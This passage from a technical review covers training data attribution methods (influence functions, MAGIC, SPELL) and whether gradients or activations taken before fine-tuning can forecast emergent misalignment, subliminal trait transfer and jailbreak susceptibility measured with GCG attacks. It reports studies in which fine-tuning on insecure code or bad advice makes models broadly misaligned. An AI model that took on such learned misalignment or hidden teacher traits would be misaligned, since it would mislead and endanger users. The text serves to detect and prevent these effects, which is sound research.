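An influence function gives two copies of an example the same score, even if the model saw one in the first batch and the other in the last. Wang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, instead estimate the effect of removing an example from one particular step. They record a compressed gradient for every example during training and then work backwards from the last step. The embedding of example z at step s is

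E_s(z) = η_s [∇L(z; θ_s) − Σ (∇L(z′; θ_t) · ∇L(z; θ_s)) E_t(z′)],

where the sum covers every example z′ used at a later step t. An example thus loses influence whenever the model later trains on something with a similar gradient. Wang and colleagues give the example of a text about quantum computing. Its influence fades if many similar texts follow, and persists if it remains one of the few. Once the developer has stored the embeddings, the effect on any probe is an inner product with the probe's final gradient.

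For Pythia-410M, trained on 1% of the Pile, a large text collection, the method needed 171 gigabytes of storage. It processed 668 examples per second, compared with 42 for LoGRA, an efficient implementation of influence functions.

Wang and colleagues tested the embeddings' accuracy on a small network trained on MNIST for three epochs. They removed single examples, either from the last epoch or from all three, and retrained with the same batch order. The embeddings' predictions had a high rank correlation with the actual effects, while influence functions' predictions had a very weak correlation. This is good evidence that the method is accurate on a small network, but it doesn't show that the method is as accurate on Pythia.

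The Pythia results suggest that a training example's influence on the final model depends heavily on when it is used. Influence was large for a brief period at the start of training and small through the long middle, then rose again towards the end. Choosing batches carefully only in the first 2,000 steps and after step 20,000 worked almost as well as doing so throughout. The early peak may not carry over to fine-tuning, since this model started with random weights.

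The method makes two approximations that matter for multi-epoch fine-tuning. It treats the optimizer as plain gradient descent even when the model trains with Adam. It also replaces the Hessian with products of loss gradients, and these products shrink too quickly as the model fits its data. If a model assigns 90% probability to the correct one of two answers, the curvature with respect to the logit is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, but the squared gradient is only 0.1² = 0.01. By late epochs, the embedding could therefore underestimate how much each further pass over the data erases earlier effects.

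### MAGIC: the exact derivative

MAGIC keeps the whole product, computes it exactly and uses the optimizer that actually trained the model. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, treat the probe after training as a function f(w) of the data weights w, where a weight of 1 includes an example as usual and a weight of 0 removes it. They compute the metagradient, the derivative of f with respect to every data weight:

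1. Train the model with a fixed random seed and data order.
2. Take the gradient of the probe at the final weights.
3. Go back one step. For each example in that step's batch, multiply this gradient by the change that the example's data weight would make to the step, and record the result.
4. Multiply the gradient by the derivative of the step with respect to the state before it, which for plain gradient descent is the bracket I − ηH.
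5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 back to the start of training, and add up what each example contributed.

In the two-step model with c = 5 and θ as the probe, the gradient is 1 at the end of training and 0.5 after it is carried back through the second step. Multiplying 0.5 by A's direct effect, 0.2, gives the correct answer, 0.1. One backward pass gives the effects of all the training examples on a probe.

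Going backwards through training is difficult because it requires every intermediate state. MAGIC obtains these states with REPLAY, an algorithm introduced in *Optimizing ML Training with Metagradient Descent* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2025). REPLAY saves only a few states and recreates the others by rerunning parts of training, so training must be exactly reproducible. If it splits a run of T steps into k parts, each of those into k smaller parts, and so on, it stores on the order of k log_k T states and runs training 1 + log_k T times. For 1,000 steps and k = 10, that is about 30 states and four runs.

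Ilyas and Engstrom tested MAGIC by dropping random parts of the training data and retraining with the same seed and data order. The table gives the LDS with 1% of the data dropped.

| Model | Training data | Probes | MAGIC | Older methods |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, from scratch | 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, 12 epochs | Loss on 50 images | 0.96 | 0.25 |
| GPT-2, fine-tuned | 4,608 WikiText passages, 4 epochs | Loss on 50 passages | Near 1 | Below 0.4 |
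| Gemma-2B, LoRA | About 270,000 instruction examples | Loss on 32 exam questions | 0.97 | No better than chance |

The older methods were TRAK and influence functions with EKFAC. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes, and its predicted losses almost exactly matched the real ones. The other two methods' predictions were of the wrong order of magnitude, so Ilyas and Engstrom had to rescale them to draw them on the same plot.

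MAGIC became less accurate as more data was dropped, up to 20%. It takes 3 to 5 times as much compute as training the model, and that computation must be repeated for every probe. For a single CIFAR-10 image, MAGIC took about 15 minutes, while TRAK and EKFAC took 20 to 100 times longer. With many probes, MAGIC becomes the slower method, because the other two need little extra compute for each additional probe.

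Some of the gap between 0.96 and 0.25 comes from a change in what is predicted. Fixing the seed and data order makes f(w) deterministic, which removes the noise between runs that limits other scores. But TRAK and influence functions are designed to predict the average over many seeds, not the result of one run. In the earlier tests of ASTRA, which averaged over seeds and dropped half of the data, influence functions reached 0.6 on CIFAR-10. MAGIC's advantage would probably be smaller on that task.

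A developer who has not fixed the seed needs the average too. Ilyas and Engstrom suggest averaging the metagradients from several runs. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) uses unrolling to predict how the whole distribution of retrained models shifts when some data are missing. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a fine-tuning study, runs MAGIC with several data orders because its pilot work suggested that scores from one order can contain noise that the method's internal checks do not reveal.

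### The smoothness condition

A derivative is useful for prediction only if it stays roughly the same over the change in question. If raising an example's weight by 0.01 raises the probe by 0.1, raising it by 0.02 should raise the probe by about 0.2. Engstrom and colleagues call a training procedure metasmooth when it behaves like this. They measure it by training three times, with the data or other settings z moved by 0, h and 2h in some direction v, and calculating

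|f(z + 2hv) − 2f(z + hv) + f(z)| / h².

A small value means the derivative hardly changes. A simpler score, between −1 and 1, measures how consistently each of the model's weights moves in the same direction during the first and second halves of the change.

Standard training often fails this test, and its metagradients are often infinite or useless. Adam's first step, for example, depends almost entirely on the sign of the gradient g, so a tiny change in the data that flips that sign reverses the step. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore add a constant ε inside Adam's square root, which makes the first step proportional to g/√(g² + ε). The slope of this expression is at most 1/√ε, which is 1,000 for the ε of 10⁻⁶ that they used for Gemma-2B.

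For ResNet-9, Engstrom and colleagues improved smoothness by widening the network, moving its normalization layers and scaling down its outputs, which slightly reduced the model's accuracy. MAGIC's results therefore apply to the modified procedure, and a developer who trains with an ordinary one can't assume that MAGIC's predictions will be as accurate.

Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred steps of ordinary training first was enough to make the part of training they wanted to study smooth. Fine-tuning starts from a pretrained model, so it may often be smooth without these extra steps.

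*MathaMAGICal* (2026), a study of attribution while models acquire new capabilities, finds that the validity of the results depends on the training recipe. It also reports that the gradient MAGIC carries backwards through training can overflow over a full run, because nothing rescales it. If this gradient grew by 5% per step, for example, it would exceed the largest number standard 32-bit floating point can represent after about 1,800 steps.

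### Many probes at once

Testing for unintended generalization usually requires many probes. If a fine-tuning run takes 10 hours, applying MAGIC to 500 probes would take 15,000 to 25,000 hours.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) reduces the number of replays by combining probes. Differentiation is linear, so one replay can start from any weighted sum of the probes' gradients and return the same weighted sum of their influence scores. The method runs a limited number of replays on such combinations, adds a forward pass for each, and estimates every probe's scores from the results. The paper's algorithm, SPELL, chooses combinations that should give a high LDS across all the probes. The table shows SPELL's LDS for 500 probes with 1% of the data dropped.

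| Replays | ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | GPT-2-style model, fine-tuned on short stories |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 100 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| 500 (MAGIC) | 0.91 | 0.995 |

With a tenth of the replays, SPELL reaches a little under two fifths of MAGIC's score. It still did better than simpler methods using the same number of replays, such as replaying random combinations. A second algorithm, MAGE, is designed to reconstruct the influence scores themselves. With 100 replays, its overall error on CIFAR-10 was only 16%, but its LDS was 0.34. Probes with large influence scores dominate the overall error, whereas the LDS counts every probe equally.

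Developers may not always need a separate score for each probe. They can treat the average of 500 log-probability margins as a single probe and compute its exact derivative with one ordinary MAGIC replay. This lets them estimate which examples made a model more misaligned on average, but not which examples affected which question.

### What MAGIC shows about linearity

MAGIC is itself a first-order method. It predicts the result of retraining with new data weights w as

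f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σ_i (w_i − 1) ∂f/∂w_i,

with the derivatives taken at the completed run, where every weight is 1. TRAK and influence functions use the same expansion but approximate the derivatives. MAGIC's high scores therefore suggest that much of the older methods' error came from the way they computed the derivative, at least for small random removals and smooth training. A model's features can change a great deal during training while its final behaviour still responds almost linearly to small changes in the data.

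Chen and colleagues' results suggest that this holds especially well for fine-tuning. When they dropped 5% of the data instead of 1%, MAGIC's score on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.78, but on the fine-tuned language model it stayed above 0.99.

But random removals are a fairly easy test. Gunn (2026) points out in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that they may not capture important uses such as removing many closely related examples. The two identical training examples illustrate the problem. Suppose training stops a little early, after a training time of 2 (the learning rate times the number of steps), when the probe has risen by 1.73. Removing both examples would undo the whole rise, but the exact first-order prediction is a fall of only 0.54, because each example looks nearly redundant at the end of the run.

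Gunn addresses this with higher derivatives. In this example, second-order terms bring the predicted fall to 1.08, and terms up to fourth order bring it to 1.62. Storing all the higher derivatives for a real dataset would be impossible, so Gunn's method records random summaries of them. It repeats training with small random changes to the data weights and tracks each quantity as a short polynomial in the size of the change.

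Gunn proves that more computation can make the error as small as desired if the higher-order terms shrink fast enough. The computation and storage required grow roughly with the inverse square of the allowed error, so halving the error takes about four times as much of both. So far the evidence that real training meets this condition comes from minimal experiments with microgpt, a tiny language model.

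### Variations on a run and the run itself

Like ordinary influence functions, all of these methods need a completed run to work from, so they can predict only variations on it.

The effect of the run corresponds to changing every data weight from 0 to 1. One could try to expand around the empty run, in which every data weight is 0. The model then stays at its starting weights, and for plain gradient descent every bracket in the unrolled formula becomes the identity matrix. The formula reduces to the first gradient step repeated T times, so the exact metagradient at the empty run is the one-step prediction.

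With the two identical examples, training raises the probe by 1.73. Expanding around the empty run predicts a rise of 4, while expanding around the completed run attributes a rise of only 0.54 to the data. Both derivatives are exact, but they poorly approximate the effect of a change as large as the whole run.

Predicting variations is still useful for planning the next run. Engstrom and colleagues repeatedly trained Gemma-2B with LoRA, computed metagradients and used them to adjust how often each instruction example appeared. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from 41.2% with all the data to 42.5%, compared with 41.8% for LESS, an earlier selection method. On a reasoning benchmark, accuracy rose from 35.2% to 36.7%, while LESS did not improve it. A developer could use the same procedure to reduce an unwanted behaviour once a first run had revealed it.

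### A short pilot run

As a compromise, a developer can run a pilot that covers a small part of the planned training and forecast the rest from there. The developer can then measure the probe directly, recompute a first-order forecast at the new weights, or apply MAGIC to the pilot to see which examples are changing the probe result.

How long the pilot has to be depends on which examples the model learns first. In the earlier linear example with weights u and v, the probe u − v rises at first but ends at −2.33. At training time 1 it has reached 0.35 and is still rising, so a pilot that stopped there would wrongly predict an increase. At time 3 it is down to 0.16 and still falling, but it remains above its starting value, so a developer would have to look at the trend to predict the direction correctly.

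*TuneAhead* (Luo, Long and colleagues, 2026) predicts how well a model will learn its task by combining measurements from a short, standardized pilot run with descriptions of the dataset. Across more than 1,300 fine-tuning runs of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its predictor outperformed extrapolation from early results. But it doesn't predict side effects, and it has to learn from many completed runs.

Even the training loss is hard to extrapolate over several epochs. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026) asked language models to forecast the rest of a run from its early loss curve. On a set of multi-epoch fine-tuning runs, Claude Opus 5 predicted a median of 0.67 times the actual further fall in loss, and GPT-5.6 Sol predicted 0.51 times. When the prompt also gave details such as the number of epochs, Claude's median rose to 2.71 times the actual fall, and nearly all its explanations mentioned memorization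 or overfitting. GPT-5.6 Sol's median rose only to 0.66.

Nadaf provides more direct evidence on misalignment, having tracked his misalignment margin at six checkpoints over one epoch, with three seeds per dataset. Across groups of questions, the link between the first-step forecast and the actual change reached full strength by step 20. A 20-step pilot might therefore have been enough to show which questions would move most. However, the forecast from one dataset predicted the changes caused by the other almost as well, so most of the pattern reflected how easily each question's margin moves under any training. A developer should therefore run a second pilot on harmless data and look at the difference between the two.

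A pilot can also miss harm that accelerates. In the earlier example with the weights q and p, a pilot half as long as the full run would show only a sixteenth of the final harm. Measuring the harm several times during the pilot could reveal the acceleration, but in a real evaluation, sampling noise could easily hide the earliest and smallest values.

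## Can gradients taken before training foresee unintended generalization?

Even a pilot run takes some training, and a developer would rather forecast side effects from the starting weights alone. Emergent misalignment is a demanding test of such forecasts because they have to link insecure code to harmful answers that have nothing to do with code. Betley and colleagues provided two close controls, the educational version of the insecure code described earlier and similar tasks with secure code. A useful forecast should score the insecure-code dataset as more dangerous than both, although a filter applied only to the code could hardly tell it from the educational version.

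The forecast also needs a fixed set of questions. Nadaf notes that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20% of samples on eight selected questions, but only 6% on a wider set of 48.

Only gradients at the starting weights can forecast misalignment. Gradients at the fine-tuned weights help explain misalignment that has already appeared, as do the influence functions and MAGIC scores described earlier.

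### A forecast from the first step

Nadaf took his gradients at the starting weights of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, so his method is a forecast. It has three steps:

1. Pair a misaligned and an aligned answer of similar length to each of 195 prompts, which fall into 75 groups, and compute the gradient of each pair's misalignment margin M.
2. Compute the direction of Adam's first step, −sign(∇L), from 64 training examples.
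3. Take the inner product of the two, ∇M · (−sign(∇L)), as the forecast for that margin.

He then fine-tuned the model on insecure code and on educational code, and compared the forecast with how far the margins moved. Across the 75 groups, the Pearson correlation was between 0.77 and 0.80 at every checkpoint up to step 375, so the forecast accounted for about 60% of the variation between groups. Rank correlations were lower, between 0.62 and 0.67. The forecast agreed this well with the results even though it covers about ten billion weights and the training runs adjusted only LoRA adapters.

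Much of this success reflects how easily each margin moves under any training. The forecasts for the two datasets correlated at 0.99. To compare datasets, Nadaf used the average cosine between each dataset's first step and the gradients of the margins.

| Data used for the first step | Average cosine |
|---|---|
| Insecure code with answers shuffled between prompts | 0.0317 |
| Harmless chat | 0.0235 |
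| Insecure code | 0.0194 |
| Secure code | 0.0184 |
| Educational code | 0.0179 |
| Random signs | 0.000003 |

The three code datasets are in roughly the right order. The forecast was higher for insecure code than for educational code in 69% of the groups, which is too consistent to be due to chance, but the difference is only about 7% of the level the two datasets share. Harmless chat scored higher than insecure code, so a developer who used the cosine to screen datasets would have rejected the chat first. The method detected the effect of the framing only because the two code datasets are nearly identical, so everything else cancels out.

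The forecast ordered insecure and educational code correctly for the margin, but the judged rates reported earlier came out in the opposite order. By step 375, the average margin had risen by 39.5 nats (units of natural log-probability) after training on insecure code and by 35.0 after training on educational code. The reversal in the judged rates may be noise, because with 400 answers per model, a rate of 5% has a standard error of at least 1 percentage point.

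The forecast also depends on knowing what misaligned answers look like. Nadaf sampled both answers in each pair from three models that other researchers had made misaligned. A developer can now reuse such answers to test for emergent misalignment, but the method would not have revealed the phenomenon before anyone had seen it.

### Removing a persona from activations and from gradients

Nadaf also tested whether a structure in the starting model carries broad misalignment. To find one without using a misaligned model, he had the starting model read the same answer twice, once after a system prompt describing a reckless and harmful writer and once after one describing a careful and helpful writer. Because the answer was the same, the difference in activations reflected the prompt's description of the writer. He kept up to four main directions of this difference at each of three layers and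 called them a persona subspace.

He then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the subspace from the activations h on every forward pass,

h ← h − QQᵀh,

where the columns of Q are the persona directions. He turned the removal off before testing. In a separate set of runs, he removed the same directions from the gradients of the weight matrices that write to the model's main stream of activations. The table gives the share of answers that the judge marked as misaligned on general questions, and the share that followed the bad financial advice on questions about finance.

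| Change during training | Misaligned in general (%) | Bad financial advice (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.7 | 90.2 |
| Persona removed from activations | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Random directions removed from activations | 27.5 | 89.4 |
| None, training only the writing matrices | 26.7 | 80.1 |
| Persona removed from their gradients | 26.6 | 81.9 |
| Only the persona part of their gradients kept | 11.5 | 50.7 |

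Removing the persona direction from the activations completely prevented broad misalignment, but the model also failed to learn the financial advice. The intervention may have removed the model's ability to play any reckless character, and Nadaf did not test whether it had. Adding the direction to the original model, without fine-tuning, made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, which supports the view that the direction matters.

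Removing the persona from the weight gradients probably failed because training can produce the same activations indirectly. Suppose a later layer of the original model copies an activation s into the persona activation p. Even if we block every update that writes directly to p, training can still raise s, which raises p. Removing p from the activations blocks both the direct and the indirect route.

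This result counts against forecasts that measure how much a weight gradient overlaps with a known persona direction, since a dataset could have no overlap and still activate the persona through s. The one-step prediction avoids this problem because the gradient of a probe includes every path from the weights to the output, including the one through s. Nadaf's experiment therefore does not show that weight gradients lack information about misalignment. As he notes, the missing test is to compute the weight gradient of the persona activation and remove that gradient instead.

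His measurements give another reason to doubt first-step forecasts. The complete weight changes of three misaligned models had cosines of only 0.0028 to 0.0037 with the gradients of the margins, a fifth to a seventh of the value for the first step on insecure code. Training that produced clear misalignment therefore moved the weights mostly in directions orthogonal to the margin's starting gradient. The comparison is rough because those models were trained on medical, financial and sports advice instead of code.

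All of these results come from one author using LoRA on one model at one size. Nadaf cites Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), who found that emergent misalignment largely failed to reproduce across open-weight models, so the forecast needs testing on models where the effect is stronger. Drake and Eberstadt (2026) removed a persona from activations during training at two other model sizes, and broad misalignment fell in both. That supports the intervention but does not test the first-step forecast.

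### Separating insecure from secure code

Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Gradient*, measured the link between code and harmful answers before and after fine-tuning. They collected misaligned answers from two models fine-tuned on insecure code, one based on Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and one on Mistral-Small-24B. They scored 6,000 insecure and 6,000 secure code examples by the average similarity between each example's gradient and the gradients of those answers.

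They use the AUC, the probability that a random insecure example scores higher than a random secure one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. They also repeated the test with misaligned answers from the other model.

| Model used for gradients | Own answers, before | Own answers, after | Other's answers, before | Other's answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.552 | 0.604 | 0.535 | 0.247 |
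| Mistral | 0.431 | 0.865 | 0.502 | 0.832 |

A forecast has to rely on the values from before fine-tuning, and these are poor. For Mistral, the secure example scored higher 57% of the time. With 6,000 examples of each kind, sampling error in the AUC should rarely exceed 0.01, so both starting models probably distinguish the two kinds of code, but in opposite directions. A developer would not know in advance which direction to trust. In smaller Qwen coding models that had not been fine-tuned on insecure code, the AUC ranged from 0.507 to 0.590.

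The AUC of 0.865 for Mistral doesn't show that misalignment can be predicted before training, because the gradients come from a model that was already misaligned. That model had also trained on the insecure examples but not the secure ones, which may account for part of the separation. A model fine-tuned on secure code would be a useful control. Even a perfect AUC would show only that the score separates insecure code from secure code, not that the highest-scoring examples cause the most misalignment.

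### Filtering instruction data before training

Reddy and colleagues had more success with a less distant link, the one between ordinary instruction data and compliance with harmful requests. They compared the gradient of each of the 939,343 instruction examples in Tulu 3 with the gradients of 43,469 unsafe answers. They then removed the 20% of examples whose gradients were most similar to those of the unsafe answers and called the remainder SafeTulu.

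To reduce computation, they used only the last four blocks of the network and compressed each layer's gradient to 64 numbers. Processing the whole dataset took about an hour on eight H100 GPUs. The gradients came from Qwen3-0.6B before any fine-tuning on Tulu, and the researchers then trained four larger models on the filtered data. SafeTulu is therefore based on a forecast, but its gradients don't come from the starting weights of the models it was meant to protect.

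The researchers tested safety with GCG, an attack that searches for text to append to a harmful request so that the model complies. The table gives the attack's success rate (%), averaged over three training runs.

| Data removed | Qwen 1.7B | Llama 1B | Olmo 1B | Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.7 | 38.0 | 48.3 | 11.7 |
| Random 20% | 52.0 | 40.0 | 48.0 | 9.7 |
| 20% rated least safe by a language model | 47.3 | 39.0 | 46.3 | 8.7 |
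| 20% chosen by an earlier gradient method | 46.3 | 35.3 | 49.0 | 9.3 |
| 20% chosen for SafeTulu | 37.0 | 30.3 | 41.3 | 7.0 |

SafeTulu gave the lowest attack success rate for every model. The reported reduction of "up to 22%" is relative and corresponds to 10.7 percentage points for Qwen. Against a second attack, which builds up to the harmful request over several turns, the success rate fell by 3.0 to 6.7 points. Scores on general knowledge, mathematics, coding and medicine mostly stayed close to those of models trained on all the data.

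This is the best evidence here that gradients taken before training can improve its outcome. Random removal had no consistent effect, so the benefit comes from the choice of examples. The language model's ratings helped much less, which suggests that the gradients contain information that is hard to see in the text. The removed mathematics examples, for instance, more often contained failed attempts to run code, although the researchers did not test whether such examples cause harm.

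However, the researchers could not tell from the similarity scores how much data to remove. For Llama 1B, the attack's success rate fell steadily from 38.0% to 30.3% as they removed up to 20% of the data, then rose to 39.0% when they removed 40%. They found the best share to remove by training models and testing them.

### Ranking bad advice after training

Fine-tuning on a dataset in which every example is bad can also make a model broadly misaligned, and some examples may matter more than others. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, studied this with 5,900 examples of wrong career advice and similar sets about cars and education. They took gradients at the last checkpoint of a misaligned model, so their scores are explanations rather than predictions. For the probe, they sampled ten answers to each of 44 questions and weighted each answer's gradient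 by how misaligned the answer was compared with the model's other answers to the same question.

They then removed 20% of the examples and retrained OLMo 3 7B, 12 times for each way of choosing which to remove. Training on all the career advice made about 45% of answers misaligned, and removing a random fifth barely changed that rate. Removing the most influential fifth, according to influence functions with EKFAC, lowered it to about 40%. Removing the least influential fifth raised it to almost 55%.

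The baseline was WildGuard, a classifier that rates the harmfulness of text. Removing the examples it rated most harmful had no significant effect, and removing those it rated least harmful raised the rate only to about 47%. Influence functions therefore captured something that WildGuard missed. The cosine similarity between gradients worked almost as well as EKFAC, so EKFAC's curvature correction added little.

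The ranking had a larger effect when the researchers used it to choose a small training set. Compared with training on a random tenth of the data, training on the most influential tenth raised the misalignment rate by about 20 points, and training on the least influential tenth lowered it by about 20. Cleaning the full dataset is harder because the remaining bad examples can have the same effect as the ones the developer removes, as with the two identical examples earlier. Some of the difference may also come from how well the models learned the task. Training on the least influential fifth reduced bad answers on the training topic from about 95% to slightly below 80%.

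Scores from one model were less useful for another. Rankings from different training runs of the same model correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, while rankings from different models often correlated much less, and sometimes negatively. For OLMo, filtering with another model's scores generally changed misalignment less than filtering with its own. SafeTulu did transfer from a small Qwen model to several others, so how well a ranking transfers may depend on the behaviour and the data.

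Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, looked for a probe that depends less on the wording of particular answers. They replaced the usual probe with the strength of a concept v, such as an "evil" direction, in the model's activations a:

influence = ∇(v · a(x)) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

Here x is a test input, z is a training example and H is the Hessian. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B on four datasets, each with half harmless and half flawed examples. They took these gradients from the fine-tuned models, then filtered the data and trained again.

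For Qwen, removing the highest-scoring examples substantially reduced a judge's rating of how evil the answers were, and Concept Influence worked better than ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on all the insecure-code data gave a rating near 1 out of 100, while training on only the 10 to 20% of examples with the highest influence gave ratings about ten times as high. Testing only the model trained on the full dataset would have missed how harmful a small part of the data could be.

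Kowal and colleagues also derive scores that take less compute by dropping the Hessian and most of the gradient calculation. The simplest, v · a(z), is an activation-based forecast that measures only how strongly the original model's activations on a training example point along the concept. Training on all of a real instruction dataset raised the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 and the instruction-following score from 38 to 67. Training on the 5% of examples that this method ranked safest gave the same instruction-following score with an evil rating of 0.8. The method was less reliable when the training topic was far from the behaviour of interest, and on a dataset of mathematical mistakes it sometimes failed to find the harmful examples at all.

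### Subliminal learning: a guarantee for one step

A theorem describes the direction of the first training step for one kind of unintended generalization, called subliminal learning. Cloud and colleagues described this effect in 2025, in which a student model trained on a teacher's outputs acquires a trait of the teacher that those outputs do not visibly contain. The trait can be misalignment, even if all the training data look safe.

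Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, explain the theorem as a statement about two gradients at the starting weights. The teacher and the student must start from the same weights θ₀, or very close to them. Suppose the teacher takes one small step of size α to reduce a loss T that measures the trait, so its weights change by

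Δ_T = −α ∇T(θ₀).

The student then takes one step of size η to match the teacher's outputs under squared loss. Let J contain the first derivatives of those outputs with respect to the weights. To first order, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by JΔ_T, so the student's weights change by

Δ_S = η JᵀJ Δ_T.

The resulting change in the trait loss is

∇T(θ₀) · Δ_S = −(η/α) ‖JΔ_T‖².

To first order, the student's trait loss cannot rise, whatever inputs the student trains on, because a square cannot be negative. The loss falls unless the teacher's change had no effect on the outputs the student imitates.

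The square arises because J enters the calculation twice, once through the difference between the outputs and once through the student's gradient. If the teacher and student start from different weights, the two factors differ and their product can have either sign. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) expresses the same condition with kernels. In its experiments with handwritten digits, the student acquired the teacher's ability only when both had started from the same weights.

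The guarantee can fail for longer training even if the features never change. Suppose a teacher's fine-tuning raises a weight u by 3 and lowers a weight v by 1, so the trait, u + v, rises by 2. If the outputs that the student imitates depend only on v, the student lowers v by 1. Its weights are now closer to the teacher's, but its trait has fallen by 1. This cannot happen if the teacher takes only a single step on the trait loss, because that step would raise u and v equally.

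Changing features cause further problems. *Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the original proof as applying near the starting point that the teacher and student share. As the teacher moves further from that point, its outputs at first give the student a clearer signal, but many training steps may recover a smaller share of the teacher's change.

Kitkana and Arora tested how long the alignment lasts in a small network. The teacher learned to classify handwritten digits. The student trained for five epochs on images of random noise. It learned to match only three extra outputs of the teacher, which the teacher had never used for the task. Across 100 runs, the student classified an average of 55% of real digits correctly, compared with about 10% for guessing.

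They recomputed the two gradients throughout the student's training, so they were analyzing a run rather than forecasting one. The gradients had a positive inner product at 78% of the steps, although their average cosine was only 0.0075. When the researchers removed the part of each update that reduced the trait loss, accuracy fell to 10%, while the student matched the extra outputs about as well as before. A tiny alignment can therefore have a large effect if it persists for hundreds of steps. But the final accuracy ranged from 26% to 76% across runs that all met the theorem's starting condition, so the condition alone does little to predict the size of the effect.

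The evidence from language models is mixed. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026), teachers with a preference, such as a liking for cats, wrote number sequences to train students. In three models, students acquired the preference with LoRA and Adam but not with full fine-tuning. Plain stochastic gradient descent also failed to transfer the preference, although it reached a similarly low training loss and is the closest of these methods to the theorem's assumptions. *Subliminal Steering* (2026) did find transfer with full fine-tuning, and with plain stochastic gradient descent after enough searching over training settings. Its teachers had a steering vector added to their activations, which may have produced a stronger signal.

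These results don't contradict the theorem, because an effect can have the guaranteed sign and still be too small to notice. For a developer, the theorem is mainly a reason to check where training data came from. If a model with the same starting weights wrote the data, filtering the text for harmful content does not rule out transfer.

### Ranking examples, comparing datasets and predicting rates

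Ranking the examples in one dataset is the easiest task for a first-order forecast, and a developer who removes a fifth of the data can tolerate many mistakes in the ranking. SafeTulu shows that gradients from before training can be good enough for this, but in the results for insecure code they can be close to useless when the harmful behaviour is very different from the training data.

Comparing datasets is harder, because chat and code differ in format, length and style, and these differences also affect the gradients. Some such difference made Nadaf's harmless chat score higher than insecure code, but he could not identify which. As with pilot runs, a developer can reduce the problem by comparing the result with that for harmless data, ideally with the same format and topics. The probe must also distinguish data that causes misalignment from data that doesn't. In another of Nadaf's experiments,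 training on bad data from four domains raised the log-probability of misaligned answers by 128 nats, and training on a matched harmless mixture raised it by 115, so even a perfect forecast of that log-probability would have made the two datasets look similar. Yet the judge marked 26.9% of answers as misaligned after training on the bad data and 1.0% after training on the harmless mixture.

Predicting a rate requires the size of the effect as well. In Nadaf's insecure-code runs, the average margin rose by 37.4 nats by step 20 and by 39.5 by step 375. With a constant learning rate, repeating the first step would predict a rise about 19 times as large by step 375 as by step 20, but the actual rise was only 6% larger. A developer would need at least a short run to learn the scale, and would then have to convert the margin into a share of judged answers, a conversion that put Nadaf's two code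 datasets in the wrong order. If the harm starts at second order, as in the quartic law, the first-order forecast may be zero to begin with. None of these studies used gradients at the starting weights to predict a rate of misaligned answers, so a developer who needs that number still has to train a model and sample from it.

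## Do other forecasts made before training do better?

A developer can also forecast the effects of a planned run without using the model's gradients, by inspecting its activations on the training data, imitating the training with a prompt, asking a language model to read the dataset, or training a different model on it. Some of these methods need only forward passes, and they are a baseline that gradient forecasts should beat.

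### Adding the data's average activations to the model

*From Data to Behavior* simulates fine-tuning without changing any weights:

1. Run the starting model on the training examples and record the activations at the last token in every layer.
2. Average them over the examples to get one vector h per layer.
3. While the model answers test questions, replace its activations a in each layer with a + αh.
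4. Count how often the answers show the behaviour.

The 23.2% forecast mentioned earlier was for how often Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct would name the panda as its favourite animal, and the actual rate was 63.4%. The training data came from a model instructed to love pandas, and the researchers had filtered out anything that looked related to pandas. The table gives their results (%) for Qwen3-14B on three similar preferences and on the share of unsafe answers to 200 attack prompts.

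| Behaviour and training data | Before tuning | After tuning | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefers pandas | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| Prefers New York City | 75.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |
| Prefers Ronald Reagan | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
| Prefers the UK | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Unsafe answers, harmless instructions | 40.8 | 44.9 | 52.1 |
| Unsafe answers, harmless instructions about safety | 40.8 | 41.9 | 47.3 |
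| Unsafe answers, secure code | 40.8 | 47.9 | 45.1 |
| Unsafe answers, insecure code | 40.8 | 45.4 | 44.9 |

The forecast got the direction right in seven of the eight cases, but a rule that always predicts an increase would have done as well. For Reagan, the forecast was a rise of 12.6 points, but the actual rise was 89. For New York, it predicted a rise, but the preference almost vanished.

These errors all come from α, which plays the role that the learning rate and the number of steps play in a one-step prediction. The researchers chose α by trying values from 0 to 8 and keeping the one that brought out the behaviour most strongly while the answers stayed coherent, so it doesn't depend on the planned training. The forecast is therefore the same for one epoch as for ten, and because the method picks the strongest expression of a behaviour, it can hardly predict a decrease. The direction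 of h also matters less than one would hope. For the harmless instructions about safety, adding 2h raised the unsafe rate to 47.3%, and subtracting 2h raised it to 48.0%.

The researchers also tested the method on ordinary data without a hidden preference. Its forecast changes for all four preferences fell below the threshold for counting as an effect, but training on these data cut the preference for New York from 75.8% to 0.8%.

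The method's main advantage is speed. On one A100 GPU, the panda forecast for Qwen3-14B took 449 seconds and LoRA tuning took 2,519. For Gemma-3-12b-it, the times were 708 and 7,371 seconds. Across the paper's four comparisons, the forecast took 10% to 27% as long as tuning. A keyword search and a GPT-4o judge would have needed less time, but neither detected any of the hidden preferences.

### Projecting the data onto a persona direction

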